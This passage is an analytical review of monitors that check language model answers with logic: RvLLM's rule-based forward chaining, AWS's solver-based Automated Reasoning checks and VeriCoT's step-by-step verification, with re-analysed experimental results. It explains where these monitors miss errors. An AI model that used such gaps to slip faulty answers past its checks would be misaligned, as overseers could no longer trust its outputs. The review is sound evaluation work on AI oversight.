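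This part of RvLLM always returns the same result for the same facts and rules. A reviewer can trace an alarm back to the facts and rules that produced it, and check each fact against the text. That is much easier than judging whether a language model's written explanation is sound.

One rule's conclusion can also serve as a condition for another. Suppose the perception agent records that Alex is on a train but leaves InRailway(Alex) unknown. With the extra rule InTrain(x) ⇒ InRailway(x), the program could derive that Alex is on railway premises and then apply the gum rule.

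It is unclear whether this works under Level-1. A complete match requires every condition to have a truth value, and Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether Unknown counts as one. If it does not, the program discards the gum rule for Alex before chaining begins, so the extra rule cannot help.

### The follow-up question

Forward chaining often produces a new fact that appears nowhere in the text, without reaching a contradiction. RvLLM then asks the target model about this fact and compares the reply with what the rules imply.

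In the number example, forward chaining derives IsGreater(151.2, 152) from the model's original answer and the multiplication rule. RvLLM then queries the target model about this comparison, and a response of "no" triggers the alarm.

The products 151.2 and 152 are needed to write the question, but RvLLM relies entirely on the target model to determine which is greater. The result therefore depends on both of the model's answers, as the table shows for a case where the perception agent makes no mistakes.

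| Original answer | Answer to the follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No alarm, correctly |
| Wrong | Right | Alarm, correctly |
| Wrong | Wrong | No alarm, so the monitor misses the error |
| Right | Wrong | False alarm about the original answer |

If a model that has made a mistake answers the follow-up correctly 70% of the time, the monitor catches 70% of its mistakes. If the model always repeats the mistake, the monitor catches none. Detectors that compare samples have the same weakness, although a well-chosen rule can reduce it by leading to an easier question.

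The choice of multiplier therefore matters. A model may rank 15.12 above 15.2 because it compares the 12 with the 2 after the decimal point. Multiplying both numbers by 10 gives 151.2 and 152, whose whole-number parts differ, and multiplying by 100 gives 1,512 and 1,520, which have no decimals. But multiplying by 0.1 gives 1.512 and 1.52, which could cause the same confusion. The rule permits all three multipliers because they are positive, so the question's usefulness depends only on which one the perception agent chooses.

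This is a roundabout way to compare numbers, since a line of ordinary code could do it exactly. The example mainly shows how a rule can link two answers when the monitor cannot check either one directly. Cross-examination by a second model also uses linked questions, but the expected reply comes from that second model, which may get it wrong. In RvLLM, the expected reply follows from the rule and the tested model's earlier answer.

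The target model still supplies both answers, and in the number experiment it also served as the perception agent. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a checker that combines fixed rules with a neural model. The paper rejects self-verification because a model's checks would share the biases that caused its errors. RvLLM is less exposed to this problem because a program, not the model, decides whether the answers conflict. But it cannot detect an error that affects both answers in the same way.

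Follow-up questions also fit mathematical rules better than legal ones. In the story, the stranger is on the train, so the gum rule implies that the stranger is not chewing gum. The law requires this, but the stranger may be chewing gum anyway. ESL has the same notation for "must not chew gum" and "does not chew gum". This isn't a problem when the text already states that someone is chewing gum, as it does for Alex. But if RvLLM queried the target model about the stranger, the reply would not show whether the model had made a mistake.

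### Contradictions that the program misses

The program has no knowledge beyond the rules it receives. To a reader, it is obvious that two numbers cannot each be greater than the other. To the program, IsGreater is only a name. Suppose a model claims in one sentence that 15.12 is greater than 15.2 and in another that 15.2 is greater than 15.12. With the multiplication rule alone, forward chaining finds no contradiction. The expert would have to add a rule such as

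IsGreater(x, y) ⇒ ¬IsGreater(y, x)

RvLLM misses other contradictions even when the rules are complete, because forward chaining never works backward from a conclusion. For example, given the rule "if A, then B" and the fact that B is false, RvLLM does not infer that A is false.

Suppose a railway has two rules:

- HasTicket(x) ⇒ MayTravel(x)
- ¬HasTicket(x) ⇒ PaysFine(x)

A chatbot tells Alex, who has not mentioned a ticket, "You may not travel, but you will not have to pay a fine." This answer breaks the rules whether or not Alex has a ticket, because Alex may travel with a ticket and has to pay a fine without one.

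RvLLM would miss the error. The perception agent marks MayTravel(Alex) and PaysFine(Alex) as false and HasTicket(Alex) as unknown. Neither rule's condition is in the true set, so the program cannot apply either rule. It derives no new fact, so it generates no follow-up question.

An expert could fix this case by adding the contrapositive of the travel rule, ¬MayTravel(x) ⇒ ¬HasTicket(x). The program would then derive that Alex has no ticket, conclude that Alex must pay a fine, and find the contradiction. Even with the contrapositive of every rule, however, the program could miss contradictions that appear only when it assumes an unknown statement is true, then assumes it is false, and finds a conflict each time. An SMT solver can test both assumptions, and it would catch the chatbot's error without the added rule.

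For these reasons, an answer that raises no alarm may still be wrong. Forward chaining found no contradiction, but it used only the available rules and the extracted facts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ESL cannot express more complex knowledge and that RvLLM has only one method of reasoning. They plan to extend both.

### How RvLLM differs from older expert systems

Forward chaining was already common in expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that answered questions in a specialist field by applying "if-then" rules. Zhang and colleagues say expert systems declined because they could not cope with incomplete information and because nobody could write enough rules to cover the complexity of the real world.

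RvLLM reduces both problems by having the target model answer the question and using the rules only to check the answer. An expert system with a missing rule might be unable to answer at all, whereas a monitor with a missing rule fails to detect one kind of error but can still catch others. Experts can therefore start with the most important rules and add more over time. The perception agent also extracts facts from ordinary prose, and the value Unknown lets the program continue when some facts are missing.

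Experts still have to write each rule, anticipate its exceptions and keep it up to date, and the perception agent adds a new source of error.

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic* (2026) tests a similar division of work in medicine. A model answers detailed questions about a study, and a fixed set of rules from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, converts the answers into an overall rating of how likely the study is to be biased. The researchers compare the accuracy of this rating with that of a rating the model gives directly. When the two ratings differ, the model's direct rating is inconsistent with its detailed answers under Cochrane's rules.

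## What the RvLLM experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested RvLLM on three tasks: finding breaches of railway law in short stories, comparing numbers, and solving inequalities. They used 13 models, seven of them from Alibaba's Qwen family and the rest from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In the first two tasks, each model being tested also served as its own perception agent, the component that extracts the facts from the text.

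### Railway law

The 304 stories, including the one about Alex and the chewing gum, came from ALI-Agent, an earlier project that assesses how well language models follow human values. Most describe a violation of Singapore's rapid transit regulations. The target model judged each story by itself, and RvLLM then checked the story against the encoded rules.

A research scientist spent three days interpreting the law and writing ESL specifications for 31 of its 53 regulations. RvLLM cannot detect breaches of the other 22. Zhang and colleagues describe the work as a one-time effort because the same specifications can check any model, but someone would still have to revise them whenever the regulations change. The researcher's time is also weak evidence of how long a railway lawyer would need.

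Zhang and colleagues report 280 unsafe stories, which contain a violation, and 24 safe ones, but their percentages do not fit these totals. The 95.7% reported for safe stories matches 22 out of 23, since 23 out of 24 would be 95.8%. All the other percentages for safe stories also fit a total of 23. The detection rates of ten models fit 281 unsafe stories but not 280, so the true split was probably 281 and 23.

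The table compares each model alone with the same model combined with RvLLM. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, assuming 23 safe stories.

| Model | Violations found by the model alone | Found by the model or RvLLM | Share of the model's misses that RvLLM caught | Extra false alarms on 23 safe stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 72% | 1 |
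| Qwen Plus | 58.4% | 81.9% | 56% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 81.1% | 55% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.3% | 80.4% | 54% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.6% | 87.5% | 71% | 0 |
| Qwen Max | 56.2% | 86.1% | 68% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 55.1% | 79.7% | 55% | 0 |
| Qwen Turbo | 39.3% | 75.0% | 59% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39.1% | 65.1% | 43% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.8% | 80.4% | 68% | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 87.2% | 80% | 4 |
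| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 61.2% | 54% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 11.8% | 30.0% | 21% | 0 |

The detection rate rose by 15.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3, the smallest gain, and by 50.2 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the largest. DeepSeek-V3 had less room to improve because it missed the fewest violations without RvLLM. RvLLM caught 72% of the violations DeepSeek-V3 missed, a larger share than for any other model except Gemini 2.0 Flash. RvLLM did worst with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that had to extract the facts as well as judge the stories.

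The share of misses that RvLLM caught is the closest measure here of how well it monitors a model, because each miss is a wrong answer it should flag. In this test, RvLLM had no way to flag the opposite mistake, in which the model reports a violation that did not happen. DeepSeek-V3 made this mistake on three of the 23 safe stories.

RvLLM's false alarms came mostly from the perception agent, which sometimes extracted facts wrongly or incompletely. The average running time per story was 1.6 to 5.3 seconds for 12 of the models and almost 16 seconds for DeepSeek-V3.

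### How much the rules contributed

Zhang and colleagues counted a violation as detected if either the model or RvLLM reported it. Under this rule, adding a monitor can never lower the detection rate, and random alarms would raise it. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, RvLLM added false alarms on 4 of the 23 safe stories, or 17%. A monitor that flagged 17% of all stories at random would have raised the detection rate from 37% to about 48%, while RvLLM raised it to 87%. For seven of the 13 models, RvLLM found many more violations and added no false alarms.

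The rate of added false alarms is much less certain, because there were only 23 safe stories and each one shifts the rate by more than four percentage points. If the true rate were 10%, RvLLM would still have about a 9% chance of adding no false alarms across the 23 stories. For the 4 out of 23 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 39%.

Violations were also far more common in the test than they would be in most real uses. About 92% of the test stories contained one, which left few safe stories that could be wrongly flagged. If only 50 of 1,000 stories contained a violation, then at the measured rates Gemini 2.0 Flash alone would find about 18 of them and raise no false alarms. Adding RvLLM would find about 25 more, but it would also flag about 165 of the 950 safe stories.

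It is unclear whether the gain came from the logic or from the information in the rules. RvLLM had 31 regulations to work with. The results section compares only the model alone with the model plus RvLLM, with no mention of a test in which the model alone was given the text of those regulations. A fair baseline would be the same model with the regulations in its prompt, which would take minutes to set up instead of three days.

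This baseline may be strong. In Prior and colleagues' test on German law, supplying the right version of the law raised both models' accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, a larger gain than most in the railway test, though the task was different. How a prompt presents the rules also matters. *EVADE-Bench* (2025) tested 26 models on Chinese online shopping content worded to get around platform rules, and sorting the rules into clearer categories made the models more consistent and reduced false predictions.

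Part of the gain may also come from asking narrower questions. The same model served as both the target and the perception agent, so the extra detections can't be due to a more capable model. It missed violations when asked whether a story contained one, but often extracted the facts correctly when asked about particular predicates, such as whether someone was chewing gum and whether that person was on railway premises. Applying a rule like the gum ban to those facts takes only one step of logic. An experiment could measure the contribution of forward chaining by giving the model the same list of predicates and letting it reach the verdict itself. If it did as well as RvLLM, the rules would mainly be useful for specifying which facts to check.

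The results also leave out RvLLM's performance on its own. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, it must have found between 50% and 87% of the violations; the lower figure is the share it added to the model's total. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) used a more informative design, testing two monitors that check AI agents' actions both separately and together. In scripted runs with six unsafe requests, all six went through without a monitor, two with either monitor alone, and none with both. These figures show what each monitor contributed, although the runs were few and Ferrando constructed them for the purpose.

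### Comparing numbers

For the second task, Zhang and colleagues generated 100 comparisons like the one between 15.12 and 15.2. They followed a guideline for making errors more likely, so the models' error rates here are higher than in ordinary use. RvLLM checked the answers with the multiplication rule and a follow-up question.

| Target model | Wrong answers | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
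| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 | 26 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen Turbo | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Six other models together | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 118 | 4 | 14 |

Overall, RvLLM caught 97% of the wrong answers and raised false alarms on 1.3% of the 1,074 right ones. The paper's text gives the number of misses as three, but its table shows four. The results varied between models. Seven of the ten alarms about Qwen2.5-14B were false, either because the perception agent extracted only part of the comparison or because the model answered the follow-up question incorrectly.

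These totals leave out the cases in which RvLLM returned no verdict. Qwen2.5-7B failed to extract the facts from any of its 100 comparisons, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite failed on four. Qwen2.5-7B had extracted facts from the railway stories well enough to catch about half of its own misses, so success at extraction on one task is a poor guide to success on another. Anyone deploying such a monitor would need to test extraction separately for each task and decide what to do with answers the monitor cannot check.

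The high detection rate means that when a model got a comparison wrong, it nearly always gave a conflicting answer after the multiplication, so the mistakes seem to depend on how the digits are arranged. Asking the original question again, as detectors that compare samples do, might have caught many of the same mistakes. The results section doesn't include this comparison, so it's unclear how much the multiplication rule improves on asking again.

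DeepSeek-V3 found the most railway violations but made the second-most mistakes on these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better at understanding language than at strict logical reasoning.

### Solving inequalities

The third task used 40 inequality questions from Singapore's A-level mathematics papers, and RvLLM checked the steps of each solution. Zhang and colleagues wrote three specifications, each aimed at a common kind of mistake. For example, the left side of x² − 4x + 3 ≥ 0 factors into (x − 1)(x − 3), which is zero at x = 1 and x = 3. It is positive below 1 and above 3, so the solution is x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 3. A model can factor the expression wrongly, choose the wrong interval, or fail to check whether 1 and 3 belong to the solution.

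Extraction is harder in this task, so DeepSeek-V3 served as the perception agent for the 12 other models. Qwen2.5-32B replaced it in a second run. The 12 models gave 144 wrong solutions in total, and the three specifications covered 61 of them. The table shows totals for all 12 models.

| Kind of mistake | Example for x² − 4x + 3 ≥ 0 | Wrong solutions covered by the rule | Caught with DeepSeek-V3 | Caught with Qwen2.5-32B |
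|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization | (x + 1)(x − 3) | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Interval | 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 | 22 | 21 | 8 |
| Endpoints | x < 1 or x > 3 | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| Total | | 61 | 45 | 23 |

With DeepSeek-V3 as the perception agent, RvLLM caught 45 of the 144 wrong solutions (31%). Among the target models, it did best on Qwen2.5-7B, catching 12 of 23 wrong solutions (52.2%). The rules could have caught at most 15 of those 23. GPT-4.1 mini gave only two wrong solutions, and RvLLM caught one of them (50%).

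RvLLM missed 99 wrong solutions, 83 of them because they contained mistakes that its three specifications did not cover. The specifications did cover the other 16, which RvLLM probably missed because of problems with the perception agent's extraction. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Qwen2.5-32B cut the number of wrong solutions caught by about half, even though the rules stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues expect more specifications to raise the detection rate, which is plausible because RvLLM caught 74% of the mistakes its specifications covered. But the benefit may be smaller for stronger models. The specifications covered 53 of the 116 wrong solutions from Qwen models and only 8 of the 28 from OpenAI's and Google's. These counts are small, so the difference could be due to chance. A real difference would be plausible, though, because better models may already avoid the most common mistakes,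 leaving ones that are harder to anticipate.

More rules could also cause more false alarms, but this experiment does not show how many because it covered only wrong solutions. Even among these, one of the 46 alarms with DeepSeek-V3 as perception agent was mistaken, as were two of the 25 with Qwen2.5-32B. If each model attempted all 40 questions, there were also 336 correct solutions. A monitor in real use would check those too, so the false alarm rate depends on them.

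### What newer models might change

All 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiments on current models. Ferrando mentions RvLLM as a possible component of a system that combines several monitors, but has not integrated it.

A newer target model would probably make fewer errors for RvLLM to catch. In the railway test, the models alone detected between 12% and 78% of the violations, a wider spread than any gain from RvLLM. If a current model found 95% of the violations by itself and RvLLM caught 72% of the rest, as it did for DeepSeek-V3, the detection rate would rise by less than four points. A few extra false alarms could then outweigh the benefit. Today's strongest models would also make few errors on school-level math inequalities and decimal comparisons, so a rerun would need harder tasks to measure RvLLM's effect.

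A newer perception agent, by contrast, would probably reduce both the monitor's misses and its false alarms, because it should extract facts more accurately.

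## Checking answers and reasoning steps with a logic solver

RvLLM's forward chaining misses some contradictions that an SMT solver would find. Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a monitor sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses such a solver to check a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. An, Bayless and colleagues describe ARc in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

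### From a policy document to rules

People write RvLLM's rules by hand. With ARc, language models draft the rules from the policy document before the monitor goes into use. An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission policy:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission fee with credits worth $1 each. Credits cost $0.60 and come in packs of five. Anyone who uses them gets a discount of at most 25%.
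- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

The result is a policy model, M, which consists of variables and rules. Each variable has a type and a plain-language description. For example, isLowSeason is true or false, and feeAfterDiscount is a number. The rules are formulas in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers that puts the operator before the things it applies to:

- (=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee))) means that in the low season the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee.
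- (<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) feeAfterDiscount) means that twice the credits cannot exceed the fee, so credits cover at most half of it.

A language model translates a long document one passage at a time, and a program then combines the results. Two passages may use different names for the same thing, such as "fare" and "ticket price", so the program compares embeddings of the variables and merges those with similar meanings. Otherwise, a rule about the fare would not constrain the ticket price. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

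Unlike RvLLM's rules, these have no "for every x", because each variable describes a single case, such as one visitor. An and colleagues accept this limit because policies written for people rarely need complex statements about "all" or "some". The solver can also do arithmetic, so ARc can calculate the price of a ticket, whereas RvLLM had to ask the target model which of two numbers was greater.

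### Vetting the rules

A language model can misread a policy, so people can check the rules before relying on them. ARc offers three ways to do so.

The first is linting, an automatic search for signs of a mistake. The linter flags variables that no rule uses, rules that contradict each other, and groups of rules that share no variables with the rest.

Specialists can also read the rules in SMT-LIB, and everyone else can read an "if … then" version in English. A program produces the English version from fixed templates, so no language model can introduce new errors at this step. A reader who spots a mistake can describe it in ordinary words, and a language model then revises the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from and scores how much of the document the rules cover.

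The third way is testing. A user can write a question and an answer with the expected verdict, but if the solver's verdict differs, the fault may lie in the rules or in the translation of the test. The solver can also generate test cases from the rules. For instance, it might produce a case in which a visitor over 65 pays the full price, and the user then judges whether the policy allows this. If the user says no, the rules must be wrong, because the test involved no translation.

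In June 2026, AWS added a function that automatically changes the rules until they pass the user's tests, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). This saves work, but passing those tests is then weaker evidence that the rules are right, so users would need to set aside other tests for a fair check.

### The seven findings

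When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises P, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion C, which is the claim to check. For "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", P is that the visitor has at least $50 and C is that the visitor may enter. As a safeguard, three models translate the text separately and ARc compares the results.

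ARc then returns one of seven findings for each claim. The examples below use two rules. The first, from AWS, is that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. The second is that length of service cannot be negative.

| Finding | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation exceeds a size limit | An extremely long answer with hundreds of claims |
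| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few translations agree (by default, all three must) | "Can they take leave?", where "they" could be anyone |
| NoTranslations | The policy's variables cannot express the text | A question about the weather |
| Impossible | M entails ¬P | An employee has worked for −3 months |
| Invalid | M and P entail ¬C | A full-time employee of 18 months hears "You are not eligible" |
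| Valid | M and P entail C | The same employee hears "You are eligible" |
| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither C nor ¬C | A full-time employee of 3 months hears "You are eligible" |

The last four findings require at most three solver checks. The solver first checks whether M and P can be true together, and if not, the finding is Impossible. It then adds C, and if the formulas cannot all be true, the finding is Invalid. Finally, it replaces C with ¬C, and if these formulas cannot all be true, the finding is Valid. If M and P can be true with C and also with ¬C, the finding is Satisfiable.

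The check for Impossible has to come first because contradictory statements entail every statement. If an employee's premises contradicted the policy, "You are eligible" and "You are not eligible" would both follow from the two together, and ARc could approve either one.

The example for Satisfiable gets that finding, even though three months is less than 12, because the rule only guarantees leave to people with more than 12 months of service. It doesn't exclude everyone else, who might qualify in some other way. For the finding to be Invalid, the policy model would also need a rule that only people with more than 12 months of service are eligible. Everyday English often leaves out the "only". An and colleagues also tested a model judge, and their instructions to it give a nearly identical case as an example of Invalid. People who vet a policy therefore have to decide whether each condition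 is merely enough for the result or also required.

If an answer contains several claims, its overall result is the worst of the individual findings. One valid claim cannot hide an invalid one.

### A senior's ticket in the low season

An and colleagues use the park policy to show how a plausible answer can be wrong. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough." It is enough, because buying 15 credits for $9 makes the visit slightly cheaper than the obvious calculation suggests.

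| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash for the fee | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | $0 | $9 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

This visitor can use at most 15 credits, since half of $38.125 is about $19 and credits come in fives. The visit then costs about six cents less than the budget.

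ARc's premises are that the visitor is a senior with $35.40 and that it is the low season. The conclusion is that the visitor may not enter. The solver finds one case with no credits, in which the conclusion is true, and one with 15 credits, in which it is false. The finding is therefore Satisfiable, and ARc returns both cases so that a person or program can see what the answer left out.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, approved the chatbot's answer. They calculated $35.75 correctly, then dismissed the credits because using them lowers the discount. Neither worked out the total with credits.

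Most people would call the chatbot's answer wrong, because the visitor has enough money. ARc's finding is milder than Invalid because entry depends on the number of credits, which the policy model leaves unspecified. A monitor that raised an alarm only for Invalid would not flag this answer.

### What a Valid finding covers

A Valid finding applies only to the parts of an answer that ARc translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether it is genuine, ARc may return Valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it could not translate, but a program that reads only the verdict would miss that.

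The same page lists practical limits. ARc works only in English and only on complete answers, so it cannot check text while the chatbot is still writing. Exponents and irrational numbers may cause the solver to time out. ARc reports its findings but never blocks an answer itself.

Some checks need no language model. AWS advises customers to use ordinary code to test whether a password meets requirements, because the test depends on the exact characters rather than the meaning of a sentence.

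### How often ARc approves right and wrong answers

An and colleagues tested ARc on questions about policy documents, where answers hold only under certain conditions. They altered some of the human answers in ConditionalQA, an existing question set, to make them faulty. Removing a necessary condition made an answer incomplete, reversing its claim made it false, and merging opposite answers made it contradictory. They also included questions that could not be answered from the documents. The resulting set, ConditionalQA-logic, has 377 valid answers and 186 faulty ones.

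Each checker judged every answer three times, which gave 1,131 decisions on valid answers and 558 on faulty ones. No one vetted ARc's rules for this test. The table includes several detectors from earlier sections and LINC, an older system that also translates text into logic.

| Checker | Faulty answers approved | Valid answers approved | Precision | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 1 (0.2%) | 75 (6.6%) | 98.7% | 99.9% |
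| ARc | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Model judge, three verdicts that must agree | 30 (5.4%) | 366 (32.4%) | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| Model judge with extended thinking | 49 (8.8%) | 622 (55.0%) | 92.7% | 97.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 (21.1%) | 976 (86.3%) | 89.2% | 93.0% |
| MiniCheck | 195 (34.9%) | 954 (84.4%) | 83.0% | 88.5% |

Precision is the share of approved answers that are valid. ARc approved few faulty answers, but it also withheld approval from 85% of the valid ones. LINC was even stricter, partly because it failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases, compared with only five for ARc.

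The judge with extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoned at length before giving a verdict. It approved more than three times as many valid answers as ARc, but also nearly five times as many faulty ones. Of its approvals, 7.3% were wrong, compared with 5.6% of ARc's. ARc approved only 179 answers, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

Errors are usually rarer in real use than in this test. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them faulty, and the checkers perform as they did here. ARc would approve about 142 valid answers and one faulty one, leaving 857 for someone to revise or review. The judge would approve about 523 valid answers and four faulty ones, leaving 473. The better choice depends on whether avoiding about three wrong approvals justifies the work of reviewing another 380 or so answers.

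An and colleagues argue that this caution suits banks and hospitals, where wrongly telling someone they qualify does more harm than a delay. They count a withheld approval as a deferral, not a failure, because the chatbot can revise the answer or pass the question to an employee. ARc takes 5 to 15 seconds on average to check an answer.

### Why 99% soundness is a weak claim

An and colleagues present soundness as their main measure and aim for at least 99%. They define it as

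soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

For ARc, this score is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The denominator includes valid answers and answers that ARc declined to approve, so a checker that approves nothing scores 100%. The score also depends on how common errors are. A checker that approved everything would score 67% in this test, but 99% if only 1% of a chatbot's answers were faulty.

A company that handles thousands of conversations a day could use soundness to estimate how likely any one customer is to receive a wrong answer marked as correct. An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score higher on soundness by abstaining, so they also report the share of valid answers it approves.

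AWS's advertising is less careful. Its launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), has the 99% figure in its title but does not describe a test behind it. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99%. In the paper's main test, only ARc's soundness exceeded 99%; its accuracy was 42.4%, and it approved 14.9% of the correct answers.

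The people who tested ARc also have an interest in the result. All but one of the paper's authors list an affiliation with AWS, which sells the service, although the paper declares no competing interests. Their altered version of ConditionalQA is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

The test has two further limitations. A program created most of the faulty answers by applying fixed edits, and An and colleagues note that these may not resemble the errors language models make. They also scored ARc only on whether it returned Valid, so the main results do not show how often it identified a faulty answer as Invalid and how often it failed to reach a conclusion.

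### Rules, logic and human vetting

The RvLLM experiments did not show whether the improvement came from the logic or from the information in the rules. An and colleagues came closer to separating the two by giving ARc's rules to a language model acting as a judge. The judge approved an answer only when three verdicts agreed. This comparison used slightly fewer answers than the main test.

| Checker | Faulty answers approved | Valid answers approved | Precision |
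|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the document | 5.0% | 29.0% | 92.1% |
| Judge with ARc's rules | 3.5% | 24.7% | 93.5% |
| Judge with both | 7.1% | 34.2% | 90.6% |
| ARc (main test) | 1.8% | 14.9% | 94.4% |

Giving the judge the rules instead of the document made it stricter, even without a solver. ARc was stricter still, but its precision was only about one percentage point higher. On these figures, the solver's clearest advantage is that ARc returns the rules behind each verdict and anyone can run the logic again.

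Human vetting had a larger effect in a small case study. An and colleagues compared two versions of the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, one written by language models and one that people had revised over several hours, on 62 test statements and answers, 44 of them valid. Under the unrevised rules, 11 valid answers and two faulty ones passed, compared with 20 valid answers and no faulty ones under the revised rules.

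One revision concerned a missing exception. The policy begins by stating that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they did not travel on it, but a later part lists special circumstances in which they do. The language models turned the opening statement into a rule without exceptions. When a passenger asked about a refund after the airline had denied them boarding, one rule implied that they qualified and another that they did not. ARc returned Impossible and identified both rules, so a person could see that the no-refund rule needed an exception.

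The reviewers also had to resolve ambiguities in the policy itself. For example, it offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but does not make clear whether passengers who traveled anyway can claim it. Translating the policy into logic cannot resolve this ambiguity, because the answer depends on what the airline intended.

These results are less certain than they look. Only about a third of the tests were new to the people revising the rules, who had run some of the others as they worked. Also, only 18 answers were faulty. Even if the revised rules approved 10% of faulty answers in general, they would have about a 15% chance of approving none of these 18.

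Even with human-vetted policies from six businesses, ARc approved only 9% of a chatbot's first answers. An and colleagues attribute many of the unapproved answers to missing information, since an answer that omits a condition is Satisfiable but not Valid. The approval rate rose when the chatbot used ARc's findings to revise its answers.

### Checking each step of an argument

ARc requires a policy that someone has turned into rules in advance. Many questions have no such policy, and the answer rests on a chain of written reasoning, which can contain errors even when the answer is right. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 Turbo reached the correct conclusion of a logic puzzle, although two of its steps relied on unsupported information and another contradicted the puzzle.

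Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCoT*, present a method that checks each step with a solver and builds its rules as it goes. Most of them also work at AWS. VeriCoT keeps a growing list of established statements, which is empty at the start, and handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it cannot do so after several attempts, VeriCoT labels the step untranslatable.
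2. The solver tests whether the established statements entail the opposite of the formula. If they do, the step is a contradiction.
3. The solver tests whether the established statements entail the formula. If they do, VeriCoT accepts the step and adds it to the list.
4. If they entail neither, a language model looks for missing premises in the question, the source documents and common sense. VeriCoT discards any premise that conflicts with the list. If the rest are enough to entail the step, VeriCoT accepts it. Otherwise the step is ungrounded.

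The chain passes only if VeriCoT accepts every step. Unlike ARc's rules, VeriCoT's formulas can include "for every x" and "there is an x", so they can express general laws and relations between people.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob. The rules grant benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent.

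| Step in the reasoning | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Source document |
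| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | None | |

The second step needs the common-sense premise because a solver does not know how age relates to a year of birth. The premise in symbols is

age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

which gives 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third step follows from the document because everyone aged 18 or younger is also under 21. By the fourth step, the list already contains everything needed. If the model had concluded that Charlie does not qualify, the solver would have found a contradiction.

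Feng and colleagues also write that VeriCoT would find a contradiction if the second step were "Charlie is at most 15". This is a mistake, because "at most 15" and "at most 18" can both be true, for example if Charlie is 10. The step should count as ungrounded. To find a contradiction, the solver would need another premise, that a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth minus one, which would make Charlie 17 or 18. The chain fails either way, but the label matters to anyone using it to find the error.

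### Premises that a model supplies

The fourth stage is both VeriCoT's main strength and its main weakness. When Feng and colleagues switched it off, the share of chains that passed fell from 45.2% to 3.3% on logic puzzles and from 15.2% to 0.6% on tax questions. The share fell because ordinary reasoning leaves too much unstated for a solver to check without help.

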